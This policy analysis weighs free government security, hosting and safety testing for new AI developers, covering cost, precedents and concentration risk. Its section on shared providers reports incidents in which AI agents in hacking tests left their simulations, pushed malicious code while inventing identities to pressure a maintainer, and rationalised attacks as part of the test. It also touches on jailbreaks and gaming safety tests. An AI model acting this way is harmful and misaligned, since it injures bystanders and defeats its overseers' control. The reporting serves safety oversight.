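Slower research could cost more than all of this. *Implications of the AI security gap* expects that security strong enough to stop states would slow research a lot, including safety research. Thiergart says the strict separation of information common in US government programs would impose "prohibitive productivity costs" on AI companies. Neither gives a figure for the slowdown. If a newcomer spends $300 million a year on staff and computing, and the facility makes its research a quarter less productive,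 it loses $75 million of work a year. Adding one year of that loss to the starting figures raises the break-even point from seven developers to 14. After two years, delay and adaptation cost as much as a separate facility would, so sharing would not be cheaper however many developers took part.

That calculation counts too much delay against sharing if the developer would otherwise have built its own SL5 facility, because its research would have slowed there as well. Only the additional delay from sharing should count, such as waiting for the host to approve an update. But a newcomer that would otherwise have stayed in an ordinary cloud faces the full slowdown, even though the facility is valuable for its security because its protection would have been much weaker in that cloud. Few such newcomers would move in during training unless the government also offered them something else they wanted,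 such as cheap access to chips.

### Sharing the design instead of the building

Governments can also share part of the fixed cost without putting all developers in the same place. Nevo proposes that the National Security Agency share its techniques for finding software flaws with AI and cloud companies, and that public research programs develop ways to rewrite insecure programs without changing what they do. He also wants the government to help chipmakers adopt the government's anti-tampering technology, to reduce the time and money needed to design secure hardware. IAPS recommends public funding for defenses against attackers who read secrets from a chip's power use or radio emissions.

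The break-even rule also applies to research. If a $100 million research program cuts the cost of security by $30 million per developer, and each developer spends $5 million adapting the results, the program pays for itself with five users. Established companies count toward the five because they could use the results without giving up their own buildings or handing over their weights. A newcomer that rents its computing power would benefit mainly through its cloud provider.

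## What does the record of other free public services to private developers show?

Governments already give private companies free security, testing and computing, though usually much less is at stake than with a frontier model. Four examples show how companies respond: the US National Security Agency's (NSA) security services for defense contractors, a US laboratory that tests experimental cancer medicines, NIST's tests of face recognition software, and public computing programs for AI.

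### Security for defense contractors

A small company that makes parts for submarines may hold drawings that a foreign state wants, but have no security specialist. In 2020 the NSA set up a center that offers such companies free protection, paid for by the Pentagon. A filter stops their computers from connecting to malicious websites, and a scanning service looks for weaknesses in their internet-facing equipment. The NSA also shares unpublished intelligence about attacks. In 2024 it added automated penetration testing, in which software attacks a company's internal network to find ways in.

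Any company with a Pentagon contract or subcontract, or with access to the department's non-public information, qualifies. According to NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services*, a company can use one service or all of them, and signing up can take less than 30 minutes. It doesn't have to report breaches to the center, though its contracts may require it to report them elsewhere. It does give up some privacy, because the NSA receives data on the web addresses that users' computers look up and studies them to learn how foreign states target contractors (NSA, 2024).

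The most detailed results come from the penetration tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA* (2025) reported that Horizon3.ai's software spent 20,000 hours attacking the networks of 200 contractors. It found 50,000 weaknesses, and the contractors fixed more than 70% of them. At one research company, the software took five minutes to reach more than three million files, some of them about nuclear-powered submarines and aircraft carriers. The NSA and Horizon3.ai supplied these figures and didn't compare the contractors with similar companies outside the program. The figures also don't show how many thefts the repairs prevented, since an attacker may need only one of the remaining weaknesses.

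The filter offers some evidence that governments have information that companies can't buy. According to NSA (2024), the NSA's program blocked over 3.4 million threats for more than 20 suppliers to US forces in Europe, and 3.2 million of those blocks relied on warning signs that the NSA had provided. However, a commercial filter might have caught some of the same threats, and most of the blocked connections would probably not have led to a serious theft.

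The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, looked at these services as part of a wider audit. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that industry representatives found the Pentagon's free help generally useful. GAO did not measure what the NSA's services cost or whether they prevented thefts. It found that they only partly meet some of the 110 security requirements the Pentagon sets for companies that handle sensitive unclassified information, so a contractor still has to do most of the work itself.

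Some new AI developers may already be eligible. Reflection AI would qualify if its partnership with the Department of War includes a contract or access to non-public information. But the NSA designed these services to stop common attacks. Bailey Bickley, who leads the NSA's work with contractors, said at a security conference that Chinese hackers still prefer to break in through publicly known flaws that a company hasn't fixed. Closing those flaws would probably help a newcomer reach SL2 or SL3. A state making a top-priority attempt to steal a frontier model could use unknown flaws or bribe an employee, and web filters and automated tests would do little to stop either.

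The Pentagon has also begun testing secure hosting. In July 2025, 75 participants were using Valion Cloud, a pilot that gives small contractors a secure place to work with sensitive information. The Army was developing a marketplace where small companies could find private providers of similar spaces. These projects are the nearest equivalent to secure hosting for new AI developers, but most contractors need to protect documents and designs, and working with those takes far less computing power than training or running a frontier model.

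### Testing experimental medicines

The Nanotechnology Characterization Laboratory in Frederick, Maryland, tests cancer drugs, vaccines and imaging agents made of extremely small particles. The National Cancer Institute pays for it, and researchers at US companies, universities and government agencies can apply to have a product tested. They need evidence that the product works, data on its stability and enough of the product to test. The laboratory ranks applications by the product's likely effect on cancer treatment, according to the National Cancer Institute.

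The Nanotechnology Characterization Laboratory's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes testing in stages. Staff first check for contamination and whether the developer can make the product consistently, and nearly a fifth of projects get no further. Most of the rest go through chemical and cell tests, and about a quarter of all projects reach animal studies. The laboratory supported 30 projects in 2025. It has tested more than 600 products, and 24 of its users have taken products into human trials since 2005.

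That ratio doesn't show whether the laboratory is effective. The laboratory chooses promising products, some of which would have reached trials anyway, and it does useful work when it exposes a bad product early. *Advancing Medical Applications of Cancer Nanotechnology* (Crist, Barenholz and colleagues, 2025) reviews the laboratory's first two decades, but the laboratory's own staff and users wrote it. The annual report gives no budget, so the cost of each success is unknown.

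The laboratory accepted a mouth cancer drug from one user, Privo Technologies, in December 2023. It began work early the next year, testing the drug's chemistry, its effects on human immune cells and its toxicity in rats. Privo announced the start of human trials in 2025. Companies can use much of the laboratory's data directly when they ask the US Food and Drug Administration for permission to begin trials, and the laboratory's staff will attend meetings to answer the regulator's questions. AI testers can't offer a comparable benefit, because US developers don't need a regulator's permission to release a model.

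AI also advances too fast for this kind of testing. The laboratory's projects last between 0.8 and 2.5 years on average, while AISI found that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones at hacking by only a few months. Theft also has different consequences, because a thief can copy a model's weights perfectly at almost no cost but would still have to work out how to manufacture a medicine after stealing a sample.

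### Testing face recognition software

NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, measures how accurately face recognition programs match photographs. Researchers and companies, including foreign ones, can take part. For a test on video, a developer signs an agreement, fits its software to a standard interface and gives NIST an encrypted copy to run, according to NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*. Participation is free. Developers cannot enter the main search test anonymously, according to NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test*, and NIST publishes each result under the developer's name.

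Developers accept these demanding terms, under which the government gets a working copy of the product and publishes how well it performs. A 2019 NIST study tested nearly 200 programs from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million images. By 2024, NIST's results covered a substantial majority of the industry, according to ID Tech (2024). Developers probably take part mainly because customers care about the results. Biometric Update reports that a NIST evaluation is a requirement or a basic expectation in many public and private contracts.

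The 2019 study measured how error rates differed between demographic groups. A company that found such differences in its own product would have had little reason to publish them, but the study let buyers compare products before choosing one. The results also show developers what to improve, as AFCEA reported of NIST's work on image quality.

NIST used to run its tests every two to four years. In 2017, after companies asked for more frequent testing, it began letting them submit software for some tests at any time, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018). NIST still limits submissions, and now accepts at most one from each developer every four months for several of its tests. Biometric Update reported that NIST was also setting a minimum accuracy for entering its search test. CAISI could adopt the limit on submissions, which treats startups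 and large companies alike.

A face recognition test is easier to score than a test for dangerous abilities, because NIST knows which photographs show the same person, while experts may disagree about whether a chatbot's advice would help someone make a pathogen. Face recognition software also runs on ordinary computers, and a thief who stole it could do much less harm than one who stole a frontier model. NIST's record is therefore good evidence that developers will accept open, repeated testing with published results, but much weaker evidence that they would hand over their weights for testing.

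### Public computing for AI

*Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) describes several programs that give researchers and others access to AI chips. The best-known US example, the National AI Research Resource, is a pilot open to researchers, teachers, students, nonprofits and some small businesses. The government contributes supercomputers, and companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia donate cloud credits and other resources. California's CalCompute is meant to serve startups and researchers, but the law behind it, SB 53, only set up a body to study the idea. The UK's AI Research Resource has a similar purpose.

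Europe has spent more. Its supercomputing program, EuroHPC, has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027 and gives approved users free access. Companies can take part if they agree to publish their results. Europe also planned 15 "AI factories" by 2026, which would combine supercomputers with support for startups and industry. The plan's nine new supercomputers would triple EuroHPC's capacity for AI.

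These programs are small by the standards of frontier AI. Nagar and Eaves estimate that the US pilot provides computing power equal to about 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The 100-megawatt data center that the Carnegie Endowment modeled could power roughly 70,000 of them, and IFP's proposed clusters would be at least 50 times larger than that data center. EuroHPC's seven-year budget is not much more than the $7.3 billion in computing deals that Reflection AI alone made, and it has to pay for machines that scientists also use for much other work.

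A startup could use a public program to train a small model or run experiments, but it would need another source of computing to train a frontier model. The requirement to publish would also deter many closed developers, though it might suit a company that already publishes its weights. Nagar and Eaves measure what the programs supply but not what startups have achieved with it. The programs they describe offer access to chips but don't promise to protect models from theft by a state.

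### Did small firms take up the offer?

The NSA's services have grown quickly from a small base. More than 600 organizations had enrolled by the end of 2023, according to SecurityWeek, and 1,000 by the following autumn. GAO counted about 1,600 in August 2025. But the Pentagon has about 200,000 contractors, roughly three-quarters of them small businesses, so fewer than 1% of contractors were using the services. Other estimates of the number range from just over 100,000 to 300,000, which would make the share between about 0.5% and 1.6%.

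GAO also listed how many participants each of the Pentagon's free services had.

| Free service | Participants in mid-2025 | Share of 200,000 contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Project Spectrum (training and advice) | 21,535 | 10.8% |
| NSA threat intelligence | More than 1,600 | 0.8% |
| NSA scans of internet-facing equipment | More than 1,300 | 0.7% |
| Pentagon Cyber Crime Center (shared threat information) | About 1,210 | 0.6% |
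| NSA web filter | More than 1,000 | 0.5% |
| NSA automated penetration testing | More than 500 | 0.3% |
| Valion Cloud (secure workspace) | 75 | 0.04% |

The services that reach furthest into a company's systems have the fewest users, perhaps partly because they are newer. Valion Cloud was a closed pilot, and the NSA was still expanding its penetration tests. Host (2026) reported in *DC3 Seeks New Contractors for DCISE Voluntary Cyber Information-Sharing Program* that the Cyber Crime Center had also briefly stopped admitting contractors before it sought new ones in May 2026. Project Spectrum's total probably overstates its use, since GAO calls the same 21,535 "participating companies" in one place and "registered users" in another.

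Few contractors use the NSA's services, even though they are free and quick to join. An NSA official quoted by Defense One (2025) said small companies often think their work isn't important enough for anyone to target. A new AI developer might make the same mistake, particularly if its model is well behind the frontier. Some contractors may also not know about the services, or may not want an intelligence agency involved with their networks.

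Take-up was much higher in face recognition, where customers ask for the results. Project Spectrum is also linked to sales, because it helps companies prepare the documents they need for the Pentagon's security certification. A free security service would probably attract more new AI developers if banks, hospitals or government buyers asked for proof of good security. Otherwise, the developers most likely to apply may be those that already take security seriously.

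The nanotechnology laboratory chooses which projects to accept, so its 30 projects a year are a poor measure of demand. Its free service is also open to large companies. BASF, one of the world's largest chemical companies, applied for tests on an ingredient it sells to drugmakers. Selection by merit can therefore subsidize companies that could easily pay, as already happens when AISI and CAISI test the largest developers' models.

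### Did free services replace private spending?

Nobody appears to have measured how much users would have spent without these services. There are signs that the services replaced some of users' own spending and also led to some new spending. The owner of a small company that makes parts for national security systems told the NSA that its help meant "one less expense". The Nanotechnology Characterization Laboratory, in an early description of its service, also presented lower spending by developers as an attraction.

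Free tests can also create work for the people who use them. The 200 contractors in the NSA's program fixed at least 35,000 weaknesses, an average of about 175 each. The companies' own staff or suppliers had to make these repairs, some of which may have taken minutes and others days. The nanotechnology laboratory requires developers to do some testing before they apply, and a good result can lead to human trials, which cost far more than the free tests. Testing that finds problems seems more likely to prompt private spending than a service such as a web filter, which a company can just leave running.

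Mandatory security requirements can make replacement less likely. Pentagon contractors have to meet such requirements whether or not they accept free help, and the NSA's free services cover only a few of the requirements. The Pentagon estimated that a certification assessment costs between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type. GAO warned that such costs might lead small businesses to stop working for the Pentagon. Free services may therefore help some companies stay in the market, but they would have to cover more of the requirements to make much difference.

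The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helps US state and local governments defend against cyberattacks, lost more than half its members after it introduced fees, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026). Federal funding had covered membership for more than 20 years but ended in 2025. Many members could not afford the fees, and some states had already set their budgets for the year. Most of those that left probably would not have paid for the service if it had never been free. Companies might behave differently, but a new AI developer with little money could also go without protection if it had to pay.

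Whether a free government service would prompt frontier developers to do more themselves or replace what they already do would depend on the service. OpenAI and Anthropic both did further work after government testers found flaws in their safeguards, much as the contractors did after their penetration tests. Secure hosting is more likely to replace something a developer already pays for, because every developer needs somewhere to run its model.

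### Could users leave?

Users of the NSA's services can leave easily. The small manufacturer connected to the web filter in 15 minutes, and switching to a commercial filter should not take much longer. The NSA's unpublished intelligence would be harder to replace, though, and a company that loses its last Pentagon contract may no longer qualify for any of the services.

The nanotechnology laboratory has published 91 testing methods and guides, which makes it easier for developers to leave its free service. Its staff also help developers transfer methods to commercial laboratories and manufacturers, so a company can repeat the tests after its free project ends. AISI's release of Inspect helps AI developers in a similar way, but they can't take the government's secret test questions with them.

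NIST's face recognition test is voluntary and gives the agency no control over developers' businesses, but many developers would lose contracts if they stopped submitting software, because their customers want it tested. AI testing could develop the same way if large customers began to require a government evaluation. A new developer would then have to get into the free program or find a private tester that customers trusted equally.

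A company can stop using a European supercomputer when its project ends, but it can't take back the results it has published. For an AI developer, those results might include a training method that cost millions of dollars to discover, and competitors could use it immediately.

A secure host for AI models would run the product that a company's customers use every day, which none of these services normally does. A contractor that drops the NSA's filter can keep its factory running, but a developer that leaves a secure facility has to find other chips before it can serve its customers again.

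## Does a shared provider become a single point of failure?

A developer that uses a shared service depends on the provider's security as well as its own. In July 2026, AISI had a serious incident during one of its tests, and the private testing firm Irregular told clients about a fault that had affected four leading developers. Neither case is known to have exposed any weights, but in both, one provider's mistake affected several companies.

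### AISI's incident

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, which AISI carried out to compare two of its cyber ranges, or simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, AI agents left the simulation and acted against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions between July 25 and July 28, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but in several cases only people's vigilance prevented it.

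AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, as a human attacker would, so they did not break out of a sealed environment. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking and had not told the agents what they could and could not do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led agents to believe that the task had no permitted solution. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it acknowledged that it had been too slow to revisit that judgment as models improved.

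AISI discovered the problem on the morning of July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. But the agents had begun taking unauthorized actions on July 25, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. AISI told OpenAI on August 3, according to OpenAI (2026), and published its account the next day.

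AISI then paused its riskiest hacking tests for about two months. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on October 1 that AISI had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run and reassessed how it designs them. Most testing could then resume. A developer that needed one of the paused tests in August would have had to wait, find another tester or release its model without the test.

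The incident is mixed evidence about a public tester's own security. The AI Security Institute (AISI) responded fast, and no agent tried to break into its other systems. But the incident happened even though AISI had more expertise than almost any other tester and already knew that agents could behave unexpectedly in its test environment. In April, it had reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes, which are sealed-off areas for running risky software, worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity.

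Outsiders also target testers. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an opening METR had accidentally left. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. An attacker who stole a government tester's access might be able to use several companies' models with their safeguards off. But the attacker couldn't copy weights that stay on the developers' servers, and the developers could cut off access once somebody noticed the theft. Remote testing is therefore a much safer service to share than hosting.

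### One fault, four developers

The fault at Irregular affected more companies. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it had invented a company for models to attack in a simulation, without realizing that the name matched a real web address. The simulation also had internet access by mistake, and in a few runs, models attacked the real site. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were involved.

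The problem was hard to spot because it occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 records that found three incidents but missed a fourth, from January. Irregular did not tell the developers until late July, so the problem went unnoticed for about six months.

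The four companies then made separate announcements over seven weeks, so one supplier's error looked like a series of unrelated failures. In August, Irregular would not say whether other clients were affected, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026). A newcomer using a shared provider would want a contract that requires the provider to warn all its clients promptly.

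Sharing a provider also helped here, because Irregular could review its records for every client, which no single client could do, and one repair protected them all. Irregular says it has no evidence that anyone breached its clients' systems or leaked their data. A breach of a secure hosting service, however, could expose the clients' most valuable property.

### Five models in one building

An example with invented numbers shows what developers gain and lose by putting their models in one place. Suppose five developers each face an independent 10% chance per year that someone steals their model. The chance of at least one theft in a year is about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), and the chance that all five models are stolen is 1 in 100,000 (0.1⁵).

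Now suppose all five move into a shared facility with better security. The chance of a breach is 4% a year, but a breach exposes all five models. The chance of at least one theft falls from 41% to 4%, while the chance of losing all five rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 25. The average number of models stolen per year falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

The chance of at least one theft matters most when a single stolen model is enough to cause the harm. A criminal group that wants help attacking hospitals needs only one capable model, and four more would add little. For that kind of harm, the shared facility is about ten times safer.

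Other losses, such as the money each developer spent on training, add up with each theft. The average number of sets of weights stolen is the right measure for these losses, and the shared facility reduces it by 60%.

The chance of losing all five matters when the harm comes from having no alternative left. If an intruder who can copy the weights can also alter them, one breach could put a hidden flaw into all five models. That would defeat one purpose of having several developers, which is to keep their models from all failing together. An outage could similarly cut off service to all five companies' customers at once.

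If each separate theft does $10 billion of harm, the expected harm is $5 billion a year when the five developers protect their own models. The shared facility lowers the expected harm unless a breach of all five models would do more than $125 billion of damage, two and a half times as much as five separate thefts. Damage on that scale seems unlikely if the thief only wants a model to use, but more plausible if a hostile state corrupts models that much of the economy relies on.

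The figure of 1 in 100,000 is also almost certainly too low for real companies, because their risks are not independent. Newcomers rent computing power from some of the same cloud companies and use the same chips. If 1 percentage point of each developer's 10% risk comes from a flaw in a product they all use, the chance of losing all five is about 1 in 100 even without a shared facility. Moving to the shared facility would then make that outcome four times as likely, rather than 4,000 times.

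### Walls and second sites

A facility can limit the damage by keeping its tenants apart, for example by giving each developer separate machines and encryption keys that only that developer holds. Another option is to split the tenants between two sites, with three at one and two at the other.

| Arrangement | At least one theft per year | All five stolen in a year | Average number stolen per year |
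|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate developers | 41% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 |
| One shared facility without walls | 4% | 1 in 25 | 0.2 |
| Shared, each wall holds half the time | 3.9% | 1 in 800 | 0.1 |
| Shared, each wall holds 90% of the time | 1.6% | 1 in 2.5 million | 0.02 |
| Two sites without walls, 4% risk at each | 7.8% | 1 in 625 | 0.2 |
| Two sites, half of each site's risk from a common flaw | 5.9% | 1 in 49 | 0.2 |

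Strong isolation between developers reduces both the chance that all their weights are stolen and the chance that any are. Even mediocre isolation greatly reduces the first chance, but it hardly changes the second, because an intruder who gets into the shared provider can try to reach each of the five developers' weights.

These results assume that each wall fails independently. If all the tenants use the same chips, a flaw in the chips' protection could open every wall at once. So could a corrupt administrator with access to the whole building. If each wall holds half the time, even a 10% chance that an intruder can bypass every wall at once raises the chance of losing all five models from 1 in 800 to about 1 in 200.

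A second site makes a total loss much less likely but nearly doubles the chance of at least one theft, because thieves have two buildings to attack. It therefore protects well against a general outage or the corruption of every model, but poorly against a criminal who needs only one model. Much of the benefit disappears if both sites have the same design, equipment and operator. In the table's last row, where half of each site's risk comes from a shared flaw, adding the second site lowers the chance of losing everything only from 4% to about 2%.

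Separating tenants within one site looks like better value than building a second site. Giving each tenant its own machines costs money, but the host would have to build only one secure site. In the earlier cost example, a $1 billion facility needed seven developers to be cheaper than separate ones. A second site at the same price would raise that to 14, which is probably more newcomers than any government could find.

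### A richer target

The 4% figure for the shared facility may be too low, because five models in one place are worth more to a thief than one. Suppose a foreign state values each model at $200 million and would have to spend $500 million to break into a well-defended site. It would lose $300 million by stealing one model but gain $500 million by stealing five.

The shared facility's annual risk of theft could rise from 4% to 10% before sharing stopped reducing the average number of stolen models, and to 41% before it stopped reducing the chance of at least one theft. Sharing makes a total loss more likely even at 4%, and extra attention from attackers would raise that likelihood further.

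Sharing a provider could increase the risk of theft for a newcomer whose model is well behind the frontier. Few states would mount a major operation to steal that model alone, so the developer's risk on its own might be only 3%. If it shares a facility with a leading company, it also faces attackers who want the leader's model, and its risk might rise to 4%. Grouping developers whose models are of similar value would avoid this, and the group with less valuable models could use a cheaper facility.

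Any fixed percentage will also go out of date quickly as models get better at hacking, which OpenAI's did on AISI's Zero Energy range. Better hacking tools raise the risk for separate developers too. If every risk in the example doubled, the chance of at least one theft would still be much lower with the shared facility (8%) than with separate developers (67%). A large host might also fix flaws faster than five small security teams.

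### When every model takes the same test

Shared testing can fail in a similar way. If every developer relies on the same tests and those tests miss a dangerous trait, nobody finds it in any of the models.

Safety testing is especially prone to a single point of failure because a model's success on a test is stronger evidence than its failure. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that when a model completes a dangerous task, this proves that it has that ability, so tests establish a minimum for what the model can do. A model that fails may still have the ability, and another tester using a different method may reveal it. Only one tester has to succeed and share the result for everyone to learn of the danger.

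Suppose five models share a dangerous trait, and each developer's own tests have a 20% chance of missing it. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 1 in 3,000. A better set of tests, shared by all five developers, might have only a 5% chance of missing the trait, but any miss would apply to all five models. Each developer would be less likely to miss the trait with the shared tests, but the chance that all five miss it would be about 150 times higher.

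Using both the shared set and the developer's own tests reduces the chance of a miss for each model to 1%, which is 5% of 20%. Real tests share some weaknesses, so the improvement would be smaller. If half of the shared set's misses have a cause that would also defeat the developer's tests, the combined chance of a miss is 3%.

### Evidence of shared blind spots

Different developers' models can have the same dangerous trait. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often argued, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but models from other companies did similar things.

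The AI Security Institute (AISI) learned partly by accident that a model would attack bystanders. Its test range was designed to measure hacking ability, and AISI had not expected anything so severe. It then created a test for unauthorized attacks of this kind, and in September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried them out in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A shared tester can therefore miss a trait in every developer's models, but once it knows what to look for, it can check them all.

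Testers can also miss the same risks even when they use different questions. If five testers all stop a model after 10 million tokens to save money, all five will miss an attack that the model needs 50 million tokens to complete. They may also all rely on the developer's helpful-only version of the model, and if that version is poorly made, they will all underestimate what the model can do.

Common habits also contributed to the July incident. A practice can look safe because many respected organizations follow it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access was standard in AISI's hacking tests at the time, and AISI says such arrangements were common in frontier testing.

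There is less evidence that developers train their models to pass official safety tests. Nobody appears to have shown that any developer has done this with AISI's or CAISI's tests. NIST warns that models may find unintended ways to pass, but that is a different problem from developers training them to pass.

Developers would still have a reason to train for the test, particularly if customers or regulators came to treat one set of tests as decisive. They wouldn't need to see the questions, because a company that learns which kinds of request its model failed on can train it on similar ones. Suppose a model answers half of all dangerous requests, and this training cuts the rate to 5% for the kinds in the test but only to 40% for other kinds. The official result would look excellent, and only a test that included those other kinds would show how little the model had improved on them.

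### How much testers already overlap

No single organization tests all frontier models today. The UK and US institutes agreed in 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, and they assessed Kimi K3 together. An international network of government institutes has run joint exercises on testing AI agents. METR, Irregular and Gray Swan do similar work outside government, and the largest developers have their own testing teams.

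This overlap is already useful. When AISI paused its riskiest tests, other testers could continue, though Irregular had paused the tests involved in its own incident. METR, by contrast, had found no sign in an initial search of its records that agents had hacked outsiders during its tests.

However, cooperation can make testers more alike. The international network is working out common best practices, and many developers and institutes can use AISI's free software, Inspect. If Inspect scored some answers wrongly, the error could affect many testers' results at once. The code is public, which makes such an error easier to find but doesn't guarantee that anyone will look. Testers would do well to agree on how to contain dangerous agents and report incidents, but keep writing their own questions and choosing their own methods.

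New developers benefit least from the current overlap between testers. OpenAI tests its own models, and then AISI, CAISI and private firms test them too. A small developer might have a few tests of its own and, if governments opened their programs, one free automated test. If that test missed a problem, there might be no other tester to catch it.

In the earlier example with ten developers, two shared sets of tests written by different teams would cost $15 million, compared with $52.5 million for separate sets. AISI could write one shared set and CAISI the other, and governments could let a new developer take both.

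## What dependence on government does free provision create?

A small developer that relies on a single free test or building also relies on the government that provides it. Officials may change the terms, close the service, or come to expect a say in what the developer releases. How much this matters depends on the service and on what the government could already do to the developer.

### Four kinds of dependence

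The dependence can be technical, financial, informational or political.

Dependence is technical when the developer's model can run only in the state's facility. Larch, the hypothetical small developer, had to fit its software to the facility, and if it split its key with the host, it cannot unlock its weights there without the host. Testing creates almost no technical dependence, because the weights stay on the developer's own servers.

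A developer becomes financially dependent on the government when it does not budget for security or testing because the government provides it. The service may then end for reasons unrelated to the developer, as happened in 2025 when US state and local governments lost free protection against cyberattacks. CAISI's services could end in the same way, since Congress votes on its funding each year.

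Informational dependence arises because testers learn how to get around a model's safeguards, and some of them handle a version that never refuses. The developer has to trust the government to keep this knowledge secret and not to exploit it. That trust is harder to place in an agency like the NSA, which protects American computer systems but also breaks into foreign ones, and might want to keep a good jailbreak for its own use. Officials retain what they learned after the developer leaves the program, although their knowledge loses value as the developer fixes flaws and releases new models.

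Political dependence means that developers come to treat government help as permission to release. No law requires the test, but customers and officials come to expect it, and a developer that hasn't been tested hesitates to release. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients in June 2026 that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to become standards that everyone has to meet. Companies that stay out may then face informal pressure, so a developer can become politically dependent without ever using the service.

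Dependence on government is less risky for developers of open-weight models once they publish the weights, because nobody can switch off the copies that other people hold, and anyone can look for the flaws that the government knows about. Before publication, they face the same risks as other developers.

### The hold-up problem

Larch can turn down terms it dislikes before it moves in, but once it has rebuilt its software around the facility, refusing new terms becomes expensive, and the host knows that. Economists call this the hold-up problem, in which a supplier can press a firm for new terms after the firm has adapted to the supplier.

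Let *V* be the value to Larch of running its model in the facility and *A* the value of running it in an ordinary cloud. Adapting to the facility costs *D*, and moving out again costs *M*. Before it moves in, Larch will put up with extra demands that cost it at most

*V* − *A* − *D*

Afterward it has already spent *D*, and refusing would mean paying *M*, so the limit rises to

*V* − *A* + *M*

Moving in therefore raises the most that Larch would tolerate by *D* + *M*. With invented figures, if *V* is $100 million, *A* is $90 million, *D* is $5 million and *M* is $35 million, that limit rises from $5 million to $45 million.

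A government is more likely to ask for an early look at the next model, or a say in who may use the current one, than for money. Granting either request could harm Larch considerably.

Larch can anticipate this. It gains $5 million if the host keeps its word and loses $40 million if the host demands as much as it can, so Larch will stay away if it puts the chance of the second outcome above one in nine. Other newcomers might move in but adapt as little as possible, for instance by maintaining a second version of their software for an ordinary cloud. Hold-up is therefore also a problem for a government that wants newcomers to use the facility. The government would attract more of them by offering terms that it could not easily change. Such a promise is harder for a state to make than for a company because a state can change the law, and US courts generally excuse the government from a contract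 when a general public law prevents it from performing.

Safety testing gives a government much less room for hold-up than weight security does. Adapting to the tests takes a few weeks of engineers' time, and a developer loses almost nothing by stopping them unless its customers insist on a government evaluation.

### How the US government used its influence in 2026

In February, before the year's main events, the Defense Department labeled Anthropic, a leading developer, a "supply chain risk" because the company would not drop contract limits on using its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge concluded that the label was an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

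In April, the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job, Transformer reported. Burns had worked at Anthropic, which the trade publication MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, gives as the reason for the removal. According to The Daily Signal, the Commerce Department says it chose someone else while Burns was still onboarding. The replacement, Chris Fall, left after three months, and a Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary.

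The administration next restricted what CAISI could tell the public. In May, the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without giving a reason. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. In *CAISI Letter*, Senator Ted Budd (2026) cited a June 9 Wall Street Journal report on the change and asked the White House to let the center publish again. The halt was not quite total at first, since NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after that report.

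The most drastic step came on Friday, June 12, when a Commerce Department directive barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, and Fable 5, its public version. The ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive gave no specifics about the danger.

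Officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, a warning that Cyber Security News (2026) traces to Amazon executives and NSA reviewers. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few simple software flaws, all already known, and that other companies' public models could find the same ones. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), however, accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis for fearing that foreign military intelligence would use them.

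On June 26, the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the whole directive on June 30, after 18 days.

In the same month, two White House offices, one headed by the national cyber director and the other responsible for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model".

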